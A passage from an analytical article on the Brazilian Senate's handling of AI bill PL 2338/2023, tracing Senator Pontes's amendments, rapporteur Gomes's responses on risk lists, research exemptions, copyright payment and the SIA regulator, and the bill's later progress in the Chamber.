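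| 64 | Right to petition an authority or a court | A startup could face fewer formal complaints | The constitution guarantees this right |
| 63, 65, 66 | Algorithmic impact assessment | A developer could spend less on consultation and outside experts, and publish less | Risk-based regulation needs some public scrutiny |
| 70 | Civil liability | A small company would run less risk of ruinous damages | The Supreme Court and the Civil Code reform were already dealing with the issue |
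| 61, 72, 128 | Copyright | A laboratory could train AI on more works without permission or payment | The creative industries need protection |
| 129 | Governance of AI systems | A developer could have less testing or paperwork to do | Rules for particular sectors belong to their regulators |

Gomes attributed number 128 to Cardoso, but the Senate's record lists it under Pontes's name.

The amendments on scope probably mattered most for research. A laboratory testing a new method has no customers and makes no decisions about the public, so its main concern is whether the law applies to it. Article 1 of Gomes's text already contained some exceptions. Lucas complained on 9 July that the article still regulated the technology itself, whereas other countries regulated its uses.

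A wider research exemption would be easy to defend for a model that never leaves the laboratory, but harder to defend for trials with real patients. A team that tests a diagnostic program in a hospital is still doing research, yet a mistake could hurt a patient, and an exemption for all research would remove the AI law's protection for that patient.

For a startup with a product almost ready to sell, the impact assessment would be the larger worry. In June Gomes had agreed to make public participation in these assessments the rule, whereas an earlier version required it only "whenever possible". A company with five employees might struggle to organise a consultation. Pontes could have asked for a simpler procedure for small companies only, but Gomes's summary does not mention such a distinction.

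On 9 July, Pontes said the AI law should deal with copyright where it affects the data that AI uses, while the copyright law of 1998 should deal with AI's effects on authors. Training an AI system raises both issues, because the developer needs the works as data and the authors may lose income, so his rule does not settle which law should cover training.

### Risk and fear

On 4 July, Pontes said Brazil needed regulation to limit what people could do with AI and to give developers legal certainty. He called basing it on risk "the best approach", but he included risks to the country's competitiveness as well as risks to people. Risk-based laws usually classify a system by the harm it could do to people. Pontes also wanted to weigh the harm that the classification could do to the economy, so he asked senators to examine every high-risk or prohibited use closely.

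In the same speech he warned them not to legislate out of fear. He said people imagine that AI can do things it cannot, and gave the deliberately extreme example of a Terminator bursting into the room and shooting. In an article for Congresso em Foco, Pontes had called fear natural and even useful, so long as it did not paralyse the country. By 9 July he was blaming it for most of the problems he saw in Gomes's text. He said it had led senators to write high-risk uses into the law, leave the classification subjective and include matters that belonged in other laws.

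Killer robots were an odd example to choose, because the ban on lethal autonomous weapons in Gomes's text would not affect a startup working on mammograms. The rules that Pontes wanted to loosen mostly concerned ordinary software in places such as hospitals and training courses, and people can worry about those uses for reasons that have nothing to do with films.

His better example was that a deepfake victim will want the AI law to deal with deepfakes, even if other laws already do. Gomes partly agreed. He had rejected proposals to add new crimes and heavier criminal penalties because the bill dealt only with civil law.

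But a rule that began in fear may still be a good rule. Pontes's own case relied a good deal on fears that companies would leave and that Brazil would fall behind, and he offered no figures to support either.

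## What the Senate approved and what has happened since

On 5 December 2024 the CTIA approved Gomes's final text, along with his decisions on the amendments. Of Pontes's fifteen amendments, Gomes accepted one (67), accepted six in part (1, 59, 62, 63, 65 and 66) and rejected eight. The Senate's record of Pacheco's bill confirms the count and shows that Gomes partly accepted Amendment 1 in June, but accepted Amendment 67 only in the last week of November and partly accepted the other five only on 3 December.

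Pontes missed the committee's vote. The minutes, Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), list him as absent under a formal request. He also did not speak at the 39-minute meeting on 28 November when Gomes read out his new report, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024).

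### What became of the fifteen amendments

Pontes's only complete success was Amendment 67, a small change that removed the concept of an *encarregado*, a designated officer like the one Brazil's data protection law requires for personal data. A startup with five employees, for example, would not have to assign someone to that role. Gomes said he wanted to leave companies free to organise their own internal governance.

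The partly successful amendments mattered more. According to the transcript of the vote, Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), amendments 59 and 62 helped change the rights of affected people and the scope of the law. Gomes used amendments 63, 65 and 66 to remove what he called excessive requirements from the algorithmic impact assessment.

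It is hard to say how much of this was Pontes's doing. Other senators had filed amendments to the same effect, including seven on the impact assessment. Gomes also presented these partial acceptances as a correction, because he had already made the changes without crediting the amendments. In the same correction, he attributed two more amendments, numbers 76 and 97, to Pontes, but the official record lists them under Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira.

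The eight rejected amendments include all three on copyright and the only one on civil liability. Even amendment 65 had a limited effect. Gomes later explained that the committee had debated the principles of precaution and prevention through that amendment and two others, and had kept both principles. Precaution means acting against a possible serious harm before it is proven, which is close to what Pontes had criticized when he warned against legislating out of fear.

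### The Senate text and his demands

On 28 November, Gomes described his approach as regulating the use of AI and "not the technology itself". Pontes had said much the same in June. The table compares Pontes's main demands with the result.

| Subject | What Pontes had sought | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | Tables outside the statute, revised by a mixed council | An open list in the statute, which regulators can extend |
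| Preliminary assessment | Notice to the authority when development begins, and assessment reports later | Voluntary good practice |
| Research | Fewer restrictions | Exempt before launch, except for tests in real conditions |
| Startups | Lower burdens | Simplified rules for some kinds of project |
| Sandboxes | Support for them | Included |
| Regulator | The ANPD coordinating, with each sector applying the principles | The ANPD coordinating the SIA, with sector regulators in charge of their fields |
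| Rights of affected people | No separate chapter | A shorter chapter, mostly for high-risk systems |
| Copyright | Only the part that affects AI's data | Disclosure of works used in training, and payment |

The Senate came closest to meeting Pontes's demands on research. The law would not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A laboratory could therefore train and discard models without being covered by the law, but a trial with hospital patients would be covered. Gomes rejected a later attempt to widen the exemption, saying it was already broad.

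Gomes kept the list of high-risk uses that Pontes disliked, but he argued, as Pontes might have, that it had to be open so that the rules would not become static. He added that a closed list would give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky uses were not on it. Regulators may add uses to the list without a new law, but they must give reasons. The SIA must also report periodically on whether Congress should update the law.

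This gives Pontes much of the "living" law he wanted, though public bodies would do the updating. Amendment 150, from Laércio Oliveira, would have given business confederations seats in the SIA. Gomes rejected it, arguing that the system coordinates public authorities and does not represent sectors. The SIA's committee of experts and scientists falls well short of the council Pontes wanted.

Context also matters more than it did in the original bill. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which may be low risk when used to unlock a phone and high risk when used to monitor a crowd. In health, the list covers AI that assists with diagnosis or medical procedures where there is a relevant risk to someone's physical or mental integrity. It would probably not cover software that books mammograms, but it might cover software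 that reads them, even with a doctor checking, depending largely on what counts as "relevant".

Gomes also removed large scale as a criterion for high risk, because most AI systems train on large amounts of data and would have met it. He took internet applications off the high-risk list, calling the entry too generic. Humberto Costa, a Workers' Party senator, had wanted social networks to stay on it.

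The preliminary assessment changed the most. The original bill made it compulsory, but the Senate text only encourages it, which is also lighter than Amendment 1. A company that skips the assessment may not realise that its system is high risk and that it has the duties of that class. The authority might find out only after the system has harmed someone. Pontes's method also needs an early estimate, because nobody can place a system in a table of probability and impact without one.

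For startups the gains are less certain. Gomes promised simplified rules for projects in the public interest and for those that fit Brazil's industrial, scientific and technological policies. A university spin-off working on tropical diseases would have a good claim to them, but a small company selling recruitment software might not. When Gomes thanked his supporters on 5 December, he named the banks' federation, the São Paulo industry federation and the health sector's confederation, and said that the National Confederation of Industry had indicated agreement, but he did not name an association of software companies. That fits Pontes's worry that large firms would find the rules easier to cope with, although it is weak evidence, since Gomes was giving examples.

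### The rights that remained

In 2023 Pontes proposed removing the chapter on rights, and a year later Senator Esperidião Amin proposed the same in Amendment 230. Gomes replied in the full Senate on 10 December that he had already trimmed the general rights and limited most of the stronger ones to high-risk systems (Senado Federal, *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária*, 2024).

The compromise narrowed the right to an explanation. The original bill gave this right to people affected by AI at every risk level, but the Senate text grants it only when the system is high risk. A woman whose cancer went unnoticed would first have to establish that the software was high risk, and the company that sold it would have an incentive to say it was not.

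Workers also lost some protection. Costa asked for human review of automated dismissals, saying that a machine should not be treated as infallible. Gomes answered that the text already gave minimum guarantees and that the government was better placed to develop the subject. In its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Data Privacy Brasil regretted the setbacks for workers but supported the version of 28 November because it sought a balance and kept the risk-based approach. Bruno Bioni, one of the jurists behind the original draft, co-founded the organisation, so its support suggests that the cuts had moved the text less far towards Pontes than they might appear to.

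### The SIA and the constitution

Under the Senate text, the ANPD coordinates the SIA and directly regulates only fields that have no sector regulator. The health regulator would remain in charge of diagnostic software, while recruitment software would probably fall to the ANPD. This fills a gap in Pontes's first proposal and is close to what he described in July 2024. Gomes warned that the ANPD would need investment and restructuring to do the job.

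Amin had a more basic objection. He told the Senate that on reading about the SIA he thought he was watching the birth of George Orwell's Big Brother, "naked, toothless" and godless. He also argued that senators could not create the SIA on their own initiative, because the constitution lets only the president propose new executive bodies. Gomes gave way and changed the text so that it only authorises the government to create the SIA.

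That avoids one legal challenge, but Congress could pass the law before the system meant to apply it exists. Companies would then have duties under the statute without knowing who would interpret the open list or write the simplified rules.

Amin also asked for a list of uses that are not high risk, such as narrow procedural tasks and improvements to work that people already do. Gomes had just recommended rejecting the amendment that contained this list, but he then agreed to work the suggestions into the text. The only change from the floor in the official record is a rewording of article 44.

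### Payment for training data

The copyright dispute drew the most public attention. Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* reports that a group of artists, including the singers Marina Sena and Paula Fernandes, met Pacheco on the day of the vote. In committee, Senator Randolfe Rodrigues had read out the names on a letter of support, including Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Chico Buarque.

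The Senate text requires developers to disclose the protected works they use in training and to pay the owners. It makes an exception for non-commercial research by bodies such as universities, museums and libraries. The exception in the original bill was broader and also let companies mine works they had lawful access to. Under the Senate text, a startup training a commercial model would have to pay, but a university laboratory would be better off than under Amendment 1, which had no exception.

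Costa defended payment by comparing creative work to the iron that a steelmaker buys. He said that every industry pays for its main input, and that AI's main input is what people have created. The comparison is imperfect because a song, unlike iron, isn't used up when a model trains on it. His case is stronger when the model produces music that competes with the songwriter's.

Senator Eduardo Girão opposed the copyright rules, which he said would be the most restrictive of any AI law. He said research on data had helped produce many of today's medicines. He also objected to the duty to identify training material in detail. That could be a substantial burden for developers of a model trained on millions of pages, depending on how much detail regulators demanded. The exception for research partly addresses his concern about medicine, but a company developing a drug for sale could not rely on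 it.

Pontes's position on paying authors is less clear than Girão's. In July 2024 he distinguished between the AI law and the copyright law, but this does not settle the question. Gomes's rejection of amendments 61, 72 and 128 shows that Pontes wanted something different from the text, but not whether he opposed payment.

His party's tactics do not settle the matter either. The Liberal Party had asked for a separate vote on an amendment by Carlos Portinho to change or remove copyright rules, but it withdrew the request on 10 December under an agreement among the parties to drop all such votes. Gomes, who defended artists' rights in the same debate, also belongs to the Liberal Party.

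### The vote of 10 December

Girão asked Pacheco to postpone the vote for a debate with business and technology associations. The committee had approved the text only the previous Thursday, and Girão had not seen the final version. He warned, as Pontes had, that investment would go to countries with friendlier laws.

Pacheco refused. He counted twelve hearings by the commission of jurists, fourteen by the CTIA and a debate in the full Senate in June. He had already postponed the vote from 5 December to give senators time to read the text. Pacheco was right that the subject had been debated at length, but five days is not long to study a complicated final draft, as Girão argued. Gomes had described the underlying problem well in November, when he cited the Collingridge dilemma. Regulating too early can stifle a technology, but by the time its harms are obvious it may be too late to repair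 them.

The Senate approved the text without a roll call. The record lists four votes against it, from Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Pontes is not on that list, but this does not prove that he supported the bill or was even in the chamber at the time. Pacheco had read out Pontes's name as the last of ten senators listed to speak on the bill. Pontes filed none of the 45 plenary amendments.

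### The Chamber of Deputies

Gomes expected the bill to be back in the Senate in the first half of 2025, but the Senate did not send it to the Chamber until 17 March of that year. The bill then went to a special committee in the Chamber, with deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur.

The government has since tried to solve the constitutional problem that Amin raised. In September 2025 it turned the ANPD into a regulatory agency by provisional measure, and in December it sent Congress a separate bill to create the SIA. Because that bill comes from the president, it avoids the defect that forced Gomes to weaken his text. But the rules and the body that applies them are now in two bills, which deputies will have to keep consistent.

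Copyright remained in dispute in the Chamber. Deputies could keep the Senate's rule on payment, limit it or leave the subject to copyright law. The last option would let the rest of the bill advance sooner, but authors would lose their best chance of being paid, and developers would still not know what existing law allows.

On 1 October 2026, three days before the first round of Brazil's general election, the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) also mentions narrower bills, including one on how public bodies govern their use of AI. PL 2338/2023 will carry over to the next legislature if it is still pending, because the Chamber's rules do not shelve bills from the Senate when a legislature ends. If deputies change the text, it will return to the Senate,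 where Pontes's term runs until early 2031.

By then nearly 22 months had passed since the Senate's vote, so Brazil had in practice waited, as Pontes had advised. But the international guidelines he had hoped to follow looked no closer. According to Senado Notícias, the presidents of the United States and China ruled out AI regulation when they met in late September.
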